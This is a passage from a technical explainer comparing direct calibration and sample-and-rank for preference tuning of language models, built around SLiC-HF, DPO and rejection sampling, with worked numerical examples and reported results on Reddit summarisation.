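# Sample-and-Rank or Direct Calibration: Whose Responses Should a Language Model Learn Human Preferences From?

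## What are the two ways of learning from human preference data?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect human judgements that one answer is better than another, then adjust the model so that it gives more answers of the preferred kind. The effect can be large. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on example answers and such judgements, and people preferred its output to that of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

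That work relied on reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and is awkward to run. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) named two simpler ways to use the same judgements. Direct calibration trains the model on pairs of responses that people have already judged, whoever wrote them. Sample-and-rank uses the human judgements to train a second model, a ranker. The model under training then generates new responses, the ranker orders them, and the new pairs become the training data. Direct calibration avoids building a ranker and generating text, but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the responses in the human data may differ a good deal from those the model would produce.

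### Log-probabilities, examples and comparisons

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

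The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. Here it means the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses. Because products of token probabilities become tiny, researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.4. A response of a hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each has a log-probability of about −69. Researchers can calculate this for any text, including text the model would almost never generate. Direct calibration depends on being able to compute, and then raise or lower, the log-probability of a response that another model wrote.

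Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest use of the idea. People write good responses to a set of training prompts (about 13,000 in the work of Ouyang and colleagues), and training raises the log-probability of those responses. Preference tuning starts from the resulting SFT model. However, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this kind of training doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a slightly wrong synonym, and that it pushes the model towards weak examples as well as strong ones.

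Comparisons supply some of what is missing, and they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For each of many Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues gathered summaries from several sources and asked hired labellers to pick the better of two. They released 64,832 of these comparisons, which Zhao and colleagues later used. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which is efficient because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the labels are noisy. The labels are also only relative. Lambert (2025) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response may itself be wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

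### From comparisons to scores

To get from "A beat B" to a number that training can use, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that also underlies chess ratings. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

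If one summary has a score of 2 and another a score of 1, the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first with probability σ(1), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference between scores matters. A gap of 3 raises the probability to 95%. With a gap of 1, two judges deciding independently would agree only 61% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would correspond to a gap of about 1.6 if every pair were equally hard.

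A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single score. Developers train it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the human pairs, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. The ranker in sample-and-rank can be either a reward model or a pairwise model, which reads two responses together and picks the better one.

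### The objective and its solution

With a reward in hand, one might simply train the policy to produce whatever scores highest. This goes wrong because the reward model is only an estimate, and a reliable one only for responses like those it learned from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the resulting objective became standard:

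$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer.

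This objective has an exact solution. Some algebra turns it into a KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy must be that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses: a good one with reward 2 and reference probability 0.2, and a poor one with reward 1 and reference probability 0.8. The good response's probability rises only to 0.22 at β = 10, but to 0.40 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.25. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever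 its reward.

The formula is of little direct use for real text because the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to enumerate. Some methods still try to draw training responses from an estimate of $\pi^*$.

The classic way around the difficulty is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The current policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty and adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with better-than-expected scores more likely. The cycle then repeats with fresh responses. PPO also trains another network, the value network, to predict the expected score. Zhao and colleagues point out that the reward and value networks, which may each be as large as the policy, take up memory alongside it, that generating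 text inside the training loop slows every step, and that tuning the whole system takes specialist skill. Direct calibration and sample-and-rank are both designed to keep most of the benefit with a simpler training process.

### Training on pairs without reinforcement learning

The best-known loss for the purpose came from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and goes by the initials DPO. It runs the solution above backwards. If the optimal policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the optimal policy:

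$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but log-probabilities, which are easy to compute. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy under training, with θ its adjustable parameters, and $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the shift in one response's log-probability, compared with the reference model. The loss is then

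$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs and the other symbols keep their meanings. At the outset the policy equals the reference, both shifts are zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Say that training then lifts the chosen response from a log-probability of −42 to −40 and lowers the rejected one from −38 to −41. With β at 0.1, the term inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.47. Only the gap counts: had the chosen response *fallen* by 1 and the rejected one by 6, the loss would be the same.

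Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Zhao and colleagues used a different loss, which requires the chosen response's log-probability to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin.

Neither loss requires the model to generate text. The responses come from the dataset, and the calculation is the same whether the model or someone else wrote them. DPO can therefore train on existing human preference pairs (direct calibration) or on newly sampled and ranked pairs (sample-and-rank) with no other change. However, Rafailov and colleagues' recipe assumes that the pairs come from the SFT model, though they acknowledge that people will want to reuse public datasets. When the model that produced such a dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model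 on the dataset's chosen responses to make it resemble that model.

Reinforcement learning and DPO aim at the same optimal policy. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that reaching it would take infinite computation and data covering all the relevant responses. Under those conditions, the choice of pairs should not matter in principle, but with finite data and training it can matter a great deal.

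### Who wrote the responses, and who judged them

Preference data can differ in who or what wrote the candidate responses, from which the pairs are made, and in who or what judged them. Discussions of "human data" versus "the model's own data" tend to conflate the two, but they can vary independently, and four combinations come up in practice.

| Candidates written by | Judged by | Example |
|---|---|---|
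| Other models or people, in a fixed dataset | Human labellers | Direct calibration by Zhao and colleagues on existing summary comparisons |
| The model itself | A ranker | Sample-and-rank by Zhao and colleagues |
| The model itself | Human labellers, afresh | Labelling during training by Ziegler and colleagues |
| Other models | A ranker | UltraFeedback, a public dataset described by Lambert |

Sample-and-rank differs from direct calibration in where both the responses and the labels come from, so a comparison between them is hard to interpret. If sample-and-rank wins, the reason may be that the model trained on its own responses, or that the ranker labelled more pairs than people had, or labelled them more consistently. The reason cannot be that people supplied more information, because, as Tajwar and colleagues emphasise, no human sees the new samples. They are scored by a reward model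 that learned from the fixed human pairs.

Fresh human labels on the model's own responses would avoid the ranker's mistakes, but they have to be collected during training. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers work throughout training and paused the run whenever the labels fell behind schedule. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose human data came only from the original model. On two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a positive or a descriptive style, preferences split about evenly. This is early evidence that the source of the candidates matters for some tasks and not others, but it is indirect, because both policies trained on their own samples with PPO and only the reward model's training data differed.

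UltraFeedback's judge was a general-purpose frontier model rather than one trained specifically on human comparisons, so the word "ranker" fits it only loosely. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO-like training are now of this synthetic kind, although leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Responses drawn from the model being trained are usually called "on-policy", and all others are called "off-policy". *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines a method as on-policy when the policy being optimised also produces the data. Whether a dataset is on-policy therefore depends on which model is being trained. The summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues included samples from their own current policy, so the data were partly on-policy for them. The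 same comparisons were entirely off-policy for Zhao and colleagues, who trained different models.

The terms offline and online make a separate distinction, based on when the preference data are collected. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls preference learning offline when the whole dataset exists before training and online when more preference data arrive during training. An offline dataset can still consist of samples from the SFT model.

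Strictly, responses are on-policy for only one training step, because every update changes the policy. In practice, people use the term more loosely. PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates and gives less weight to those whose probability has shifted too far since the policy generated them. Lambert notes that the term is even looser for preference data, where it can mean just that the responses come from the current family of models.

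Sample-and-rank usually uses samples from a frozen SFT model, which fall between on-policy and off-policy data. The policy begins as a copy of the SFT model, so the samples are exactly on-policy at the first step and become less so as training changes the policy. In the DPO example above, the chosen response gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 3, so the policy is now about seven times as likely as the SFT model to produce the chosen response and a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one.

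## How did SLiC-HF carry out both, and which did better?

Zhao and colleagues compared the two procedures on one task, summarising Reddit posts, using the same starting model and loss. Sample-and-rank beat direct calibration by about three percentage points when the ranker compared summaries two at a time, but the two performed equally well when it scored each summary on its own. However, the judge was the same language model that had labelled the pairs for the winning version.

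### The loss and its origin

SLiC stands for sequence likelihood calibration, which here means bringing the order of a model's probabilities into line with the order of quality. Much the same team had published the technique the year before in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022). The paper addresses a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. Training on one reference text per prompt teaches a model to give plausible texts a high probability, but does not compare one plausible text with another. The most probable output is therefore often not the best, and searching harder for probable outputs can make the results worse. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues had the fine-tuned model generate several candidates for each training prompt, scored them by their similarity to the reference text, and trained the model to give the more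 similar candidates a higher probability.

This was already a form of sample-and-rank, but without human judgements. A summary scored by its similarity to a reference gets no credit for being better than the reference. That matters on the Reddit data, where the references are the posters' own summaries. Labellers preferred a model's summaries to those references 61% of the time, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues had tuned on human feedback. SLiC-HF ("HF" stands for "human feedback") keeps the loss but replaces similarity with human preference, taken either directly from the labelled data or through a ranker.

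For one preference pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

where δ is a margin, $y_{\text{target}}$ some good summary of the same post, and λ the weight of the second term.

The first term is a hinge loss with a margin δ, set to 1 in the experiments. If the model gives the chosen summary a log-probability of −42.0 and the rejected one −41.5, the rejected summary is more probable and the term is 1 + 42.0 − 41.5 = 1.5. If training moves the two values to −41.0 and −42.0, the term falls to zero. The chosen summary is then about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one, and the pair no longer contributes to this term. Until the pair reaches the margin, the gradient with respect to the difference in log-probabilities is constant, however far away the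 margin is. DPO's loss shrinks gradually and never reaches zero. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which estimates how much individual pairs affect training, accordingly assigns zero influence to pairs past the margin in a later variant of the hinge loss.

Unlike DPO's loss, this hinge term uses raw log-probabilities and needs no reference model. That saves memory but makes the loss sensitive to length, because longer texts usually have lower log-probabilities. At an average of −1 per token, a chosen summary of 40 tokens has a log-probability of −40 and a rejected one of 25 tokens has −25, so the hinge term starts at 16. DPO would start the same pair at a gap of zero. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, later subtracted the reference model's log-probabilities inside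 the hinge. On the same Reddit task, this raised direct calibration's score from an outside judge by six points and sample-and-rank's by one. Direct calibration likely gained more because summaries by different writers vary more in length and likelihood than several samples from one model.

The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a target text. It serves the same purpose as the KL penalty but doesn't require a second copy of the weights. Zhao and colleagues tried two targets, the original reference summary and the best-ranked of the model's own samples. They found little difference between the two, so the method also works where no reference texts exist.

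This term may contribute little. In the 2022 work, a KL penalty and a likelihood term performed about equally, and about 85% of the gain remained without either. Liu and colleagues then varied λ from 0 to 500, found that the win rate measured by the outside judge stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%, and dropped the term. However, both tests used the model's own samples. The term may matter more for direct calibration, where the texts in the hinge term can be less like anything the model would write.

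The 2022 experiments also settled the form of the hinge loss. A version that used only the order of two candidates improved summaries by 4.3% over the fine-tuned model on a standard word-overlap score, compared with about 3.5% for three alternatives, two of which also used the size of the similarity scores. This was convenient for human feedback, because comparing two summaries gives only their order.

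### Sample-and-rank, step by step

The policy was a 770-million-parameter version of T5, a family of language models that Google released openly. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 117,000 Reddit posts and their reference summaries to produce the SFT model.

SLiC-HF then trained the ranker, an 11-billion-parameter T5 about fourteen times the size of the policy, on the roughly 64,000 human comparisons. Smaller rankers did not train reliably in this set-up.

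Next, the SFT model generated eight summaries for each training post, at a temperature of 0.7 and with top-k sampling at k = 40. A temperature below 1 increases the advantage of more probable tokens. At 0.7, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. These settings exclude most odd wording but leave some variety among the eight summaries.

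Zhao and colleagues used two designs for the ranking. In the pointwise design, a reward model takes the post and one summary as input. To train it, they split each human comparison in two, labelling the preferred summary "Good" and the other "Bad". The probability the model assigns to the word "Good" serves as the score. They scored all eight candidates and drew eight pairs from them. The labels are crude, since the same summary can be "Good" against one rival and "Bad" against another. In the pairwise design, the ranking model compares two summaries of a post and outputs "A" or "B". People gave their judgements in this form, so no one has to convert comparisons into absolute scores.

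On held-out human comparisons, the reward model agreed with the labellers 71.34% of the time and the ranking model 73.23%. According to Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons, so either model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. Accuracy was probably lower on the pairs that the ranker went on to label, because the held-out comparisons were often between summaries from quite different sources, while the eight samples all came from one model. People also find such pairs harder to judge. The labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 85%, when the most proficient labellers compared a model's summary with the human reference, to about 65%, when the least proficient compared two samples from the same tuned model.

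The pairwise model doesn't give scores, so Zhao and colleagues ranked the candidates with a knockout tournament. The pairwise model compares eight summaries in four pairs, then the four winners in two pairs, then the last two with each other. This takes seven comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every possible pair, and each comparison yields one training pair. The overall winner appears in three pairs, always as the chosen response. The runner-up is chosen twice and rejected once, and the four summaries that lose in the first round appear only once, as rejected responses. Training therefore concentrates on the candidates that the pairwise model ranks highest, and the later pairs involve finer distinctions than the early ones.

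It isn't clear that the tournament's later rounds help. Using DPO's loss, Liu and colleagues compared a full tournament among eight samples with its first round alone. The full tournament raised the policy's win rate from 88.6% to 90.7% when measured by the ranker, but only from 68.5% to 68.6% when measured by an outside judge.

In the last step, the policy trains on the resulting pairs with the SLiC-HF loss, using batches of 32 and a hundredth of the fine-tuning learning rate. No sampling or ranking happens during this step.

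### Direct calibration on the human pairs

In the direct variant, each human comparison supplies $y_w$ and $y_l$, and training proceeds as before. Zhao and colleagues say this variant takes almost the same engineering as fine-tuning a model, and they recommend it for quick experiments.

None of the summaries in these pairs came from the T5 policy, but many were human-written references of the kind it had just been fine-tuned to imitate. According to Stiennon and colleagues, about 28,000 of the comparisons were between such a reference and a model's summary. Most of the other texts came from GPT-3-style models at various stages, from supervised models to policies already tuned with PPO. Over 8,000 comparisons were between two outputs of the same PPO-tuned policy. Direct calibration could therefore learn from some summaries that were better than the SFT model would usually write. Zhao and colleagues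 did not measure how probable any of these texts were under their own model, so the size of the distribution mismatch is unknown.

Sample-and-rank also used more data. With seven pairs for each of 117,000 posts, it had roughly 820,000 pairs, about thirteen times the number of human comparisons. Its labels all came from an 11-billion-parameter model, which may have generalized better from the human comparisons than a 770-million-parameter policy could by training on them directly.

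### The results

Zhao and colleagues scored each policy by having it summarise validation posts and using the pairwise ranking model to choose between each summary and the human reference. The references average 27.1 words. In the last three rows of the table, the reference summaries are the target text in the loss.

| Training after the SFT stage | Who wrote the training summaries | Average words | Win rate over references |
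|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries in the human data | Other models and people | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight samples, by reward model | The SFT model | 27.7 | 63.24% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight samples, by ranking model | The SFT model | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| Direct calibration | Other models and people | 41.0 | 82.92% |
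| Sample-and-rank, by reward model | The SFT model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| Sample-and-rank, by ranking model | The SFT model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The largest effect in the table comes from including the rejected summaries in training, regardless of who wrote them. Fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries in the human data raised the win rate by under 7 points, while training on both the preferred and rejected summaries raised it by 38. With the model's own samples, adding the rejected summaries raised the win rate from about 65% to 86%.

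Plain fine-tuning on the model's own samples did better than plain fine-tuning on the human data by 12 to 14 points. Some of that gap must come from selection, since picking the best of eight summaries is more selective than picking the better of two, and the human data included weak models' summaries that Zhao and colleagues deliberately left in. When the loss also used the rejected summaries, the gap shrank to 3.3 points with one ranker and disappeared with the other. The source of the summaries seems to matter less when the model learns from the difference between two of them.

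The half-point by which direct calibration beat the reward-model version probably means little. If the ranking model judged all 6,000 or so validation posts, each win rate has a sampling error of about half a point. Using the best-ranked sample as the target text raised the reward-model version to 83.52%, just above direct calibration, and lowered the ranking-model version to 85.51%. The ranking-model version's lead is too large to be explained by chance variation among the posts, though a second training run might have given a somewhat different figure.

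### Why the summaries kept getting longer

With direct calibration, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer during training and never settled at a stable length, whereas sample-and-rank converged reliably. Direct calibration's win rate does not reflect this problem.

The score of 82.92% comes from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint, and at that point the summaries had grown only moderately, to 41 words. They trained the direct variant without a ranker but used one to decide when to stop. A developer without a ranker would need another stopping rule, such as asking people to rate the output of several checkpoints.

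Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trouble came from summaries by other models that were out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the policy itself would produce, but they ran no experiment to test this. Another possible cause is the hinge loss, which compares raw log-probabilities. A pair with a long chosen summary and a short rejected one therefore starts far below the margin and keeps pushing the policy towards longer text. Fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries from the human data brought the average length to 31 words, compared with 27 for the references, which suggests that the preferred summaries were long. The two explanations could both be right. Repeating the run on human-data pairs whose two summaries were equally long would have been an easy way to distinguish them.

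Both variants produced much longer summaries than the SFT model's 23.6 words, partly because rankers trained on these comparisons tend to score longer summaries higher. Stiennon and colleagues tested their largest reward model on edits that improved a summary by shortening it. The model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A ranking model trained on the same data probably has a similar bias, which would raise the scores of all three calibrated policies, most of all the one with 41-word summaries.

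### How far to trust the judge

The ranking model labelled the pairs for the best sample-and-rank policy and then scored the finished policies. A policy trained on its labels will learn its mistakes too, and the same ranker will count those mistakes as wins, which favours sample-and-rank. But choosing the direct variant's checkpoint by the ranker's score and then reporting that score favours direct calibration. These data cannot show which effect was larger.

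Direct calibration tied with the version that used the reward model. This may be the fairest comparison, because neither trained on the judge's own labels. But it has problems too, since the reward model and the judge had the same architecture and learned from the same preference data, and the reward model was the less accurate of the two.

Human raters could have settled which variant did better, but Zhao and colleagues had them evaluate only sample-and-rank. In the first test, crowd workers saw four summaries of each of 100 posts: the reference, the SFT model's, one from the policy fine-tuned on its best samples, and one from the sample-and-rank policy that had used the ranking model. Three workers judged each post. By majority vote, they chose the sample-and-rank summary on 73% of the posts, the reference on 13% and each of the other two on 5%. They also rated 96.6% of the sample-and-rank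 summaries as factual, against 94.2% of the references. Of the posts where either the reference or the sample-and-rank summary won, sample-and-rank won 85%, close to the ranking model's own figure of 85.5% for this policy. A choice among four isn't the same as a choice between two, and 100 posts is a small sample, but the match suggests that the ranking model was not badly wrong about the policy trained on its labels, though it doesn't show whether the model was right about the direct variant.

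A second set of tests compared the T5 sample-and-rank policy with a PPO-tuned model about eight times larger, using summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had published from that model. The SFT models that the two started from were roughly equal. Raters preferred the sample-and-rank policy 66% of the time when its training pairs came from the ranking model and 56% of the time when they came from the reward model, though the 56% was not statistically different from even odds. This gives the pairwise ranker's advantage over the pointwise reward model some support from human raters. The T5 summaries were also longer, at 37 to 38 words against 33, and Zhao and colleagues found SLiC-HF and PPO about level at equal lengths.

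These results are all for short summaries of Reddit posts, two-thirds of them about relationships. Later comparisons have not always ranked the two variants in the same order. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same task with other losses, human raters preferred direct calibration to sampling from the SFT model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), which included a rerun with the SLiC-HF loss, the better source of responses varied with the model.

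### What each variant costs

Much of the case for SLiC-HF was practical. Zhao and colleagues compared the computational resources it needs with those needed for PPO as Stiennon and colleagues ran it, using $p$ for the number of parameters in the policy.

| | PPO | Sample-and-rank | Direct calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional models | Reward model, value network, SFT model | Ranker | None |
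| Sampled responses | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
| Parameters in memory while the policy trains | 4p | p | p |
| Parameters updated at each step | 2p | p | p |
| Sampling and scoring in parallel | Within one batch | Over the whole training set | Not needed |

The fourfold difference in memory comes from PPO's three additional networks. With a policy of 6.7 billion parameters, PPO needs about 27 billion parameters in memory, compared with 6.7 billion for the policy alone. Sample-and-rank also needs a ranker, but only before the policy starts training.

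PPO and sample-and-rank use a similar number of samples. Eight for each of the 123,169 posts in the full dataset would be about 985,000, even closer to PPO's million. PPO updates the policy after every batch of 512 responses, so a million responses take about 2,000 rounds, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes. In sample-and-rank, all the responses come from one frozen model, so any number of machines can generate them at once. T5 also processes a prompt in a separate pass before generating text, so it can process each post once and reuse the result for all eight summaries. Each training step then takes about as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues report that their largest PPO run took about 320 GPU-days.

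*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) still makes these complaints about PPO and adds that training can be unstable.

The comparison still slightly favors SLiC-HF, because it counts the memory needed to train the policy but not the ranker. The ranker had 11 billion parameters, more than four copies of the 770-million-parameter policy. At these sizes, it took more resources to train than the policy did, and it then had to make some 800,000 comparisons. PPO would also have needed a trained reward model, but a team choosing between the two SLiC-HF variants has to include the ranker's memory and computation when assessing sample-and-rank. Direct calibration avoids nearly all of this, unless the team needs the ranker to choose a checkpoint.

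Increasing the number of candidates per post from eight to 64 raised the win rate measured by the ranker only from 86.21% to 86.41%, while the summaries grew from 38.0 words to 40.5. Liu and colleagues later found a larger gain using DPO's loss and a full tournament, where going from eight samples to 64 raised the win rate measured by their outside judge from 68.6% to 71.1%. A larger policy helped far more. An 11-billion-parameter T5 won 62.3% of comparisons with the references after supervised fine-tuning and 96.1% after sample-and-rank with eight candidates. Zhao and colleagues reported no result for direct calibration at that size.

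## From which distribution should the pairs be drawn?

A few months after SLiC-HF, Liu and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on it, argued that the best pairs would come from the optimal policy π\* rather than from existing human data or the SFT model. Nobody can sample from π\* directly, because finding it is the purpose of training. Their method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), therefore uses a ranker to select a subset of the SFT model's samples that resembles what π\* would produce. RSO did best in all their comparisons of the three sources, but the statistical argument for it is weaker than these results.

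### The estimation argument

DPO fits the policy to preference labels. Liu and colleagues treat this as density estimation, the problem of recovering a distribution from data, and conclude that a proper maximum-likelihood estimate of the target policy π\* needs pairs sampled from π\*. A fixed human dataset is a poor source by that standard, because its responses come from a mixture of unknown policies. Samples from the SFT model are closer, since π\* is a reweighted version of that model, but they are still not drawn from π\*.

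This reasoning would be right for supervised fine-tuning, where the only evidence about the target distribution is how often each response appears. In preference training the evidence is in the labels, because the Bradley–Terry likelihood takes the two responses as given and models only which one wins. Similarly, a researcher can estimate how weight depends on height from a sample with too many tall people. Liu and colleagues themselves note that the preference formula does not depend on the distribution of the two responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, restate the known result that π\* minimises the expected DPO loss for any source of pairs, as long as the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

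Sampling from π\* can even be wasteful, because a pair of identical responses carries no information. For the earlier prompt with only two possible responses, the SFT model gives the good one 20% of the time and π\*, at β = 0.25, gives it 93% of the time. Two independent draws from π\* differ only 13% of the time, compared with 32% for two from the SFT model.

### Why the source can still matter

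If RSO's pairs are better, it must be because data are finite or some assumption fails. With finite data, we can estimate some reward differences from the labels more precisely than others. Comparisons between poor responses mostly reveal reward differences among texts that the tuned policy will rarely write. Kim and colleagues show that one gradient step on the DPO loss changes a response's log-probability in proportion to how often the response appears in the data, other things being equal. When good responses are more frequent, the step therefore moves the policy further in a useful direction.

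DPO directly adjusts the probabilities of only the responses in its pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO therefore cannot deliberately raise the probability of an excellent response that is missing from them. Such a response can become more likely only indirectly, through its similarity to responses in the pairs.

The policy's own limits also matter, because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses and so cannot represent every reward function. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward function the model can represent, and that which one is closest depends on how often each comparison occurs. Its example has three equally likely responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter that can make the first response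 more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the probability of the first, which usually wins, and so lowers that of the second, which is the best of the three. With β at 2, the best response's probability falls from 33% to 19% and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. Equal numbers of all three comparisons would raise the best response's probability to about 41%. More labels do not fix the problem, even if every label follows the true rewards.

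Human preferences may also not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose people prefer response A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. No set of scores reproduces all three figures. With unlimited pairs, DPO gives the highest reward to the response with the best average chance of beating a response drawn by the sampler. If the sampler draws all three equally often, B averages 63% and A 53% (counting a response drawn against itself as a tie), so B gets the highest reward even though people prefer A to B. If the sampler draws A and B 48% of the time each and C 4%, A averages 53% and B 49%, so A does.

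Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove general results of this kind for a related loss, Identity Preference Optimization. When one response beats every other, no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that it will be ranked first. For any particular set of preferences with such a winner, however, some distribution does rank it first, and the ones in their proof draw the preferred responses more often. This is better theoretical support for RSO than the maximum-likelihood argument, though it supports sampling good responses in general rather than sampling from π\* in particular. Sampling preferred responses more heavily can also make the trained policy concentrate on fewer responses.

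Other assumptions lead to a different ideal source. According to *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), if the chosen responses come from the reference model, the rejected ones should come from a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$, which gives more weight to responses that are less likely under π\* than under the reference model. In the two-response example at β = 1, the good response has probability 40% under π\* and 8% under this distribution.

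### How rejection sampling works

Rejection sampling is an old statistical technique for drawing from a distribution that one cannot sample directly. One draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and throws some of the draws away, so that the survivors follow the distribution one wants. In RSO the easy distribution is the SFT model, and the wanted one is $\pi_r$, the optimal policy for the ranker's estimated reward $r$. RSO keeps a candidate $y$ with probability

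$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $M$ is the smallest constant that keeps the ratio from exceeding 1 and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates. The intractable factor $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO.

The method works on the two-response prompt. At β = 1, it always keeps the good response, which has reward 2, and keeps the poor one, which has reward 1, 37% of the time. The SFT model produces them in the ratio 0.2 to 0.8, so the kept responses are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.29. The good response therefore makes up 40% of those kept, which is exactly its probability under π\*.

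For real text, the rewards come from a pairwise ranking model with 11 billion parameters. It compares each candidate with one random sample from the SFT model, and the reward is $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the candidate's estimated chance of winning. Estimated chances of 88%, 82% and 62% correspond to rewards of about 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. With β = 0.5, these three candidates have acceptance probabilities of

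- exp(0) = 1
- exp(−1) = 0.37
- exp(−3) = 0.05

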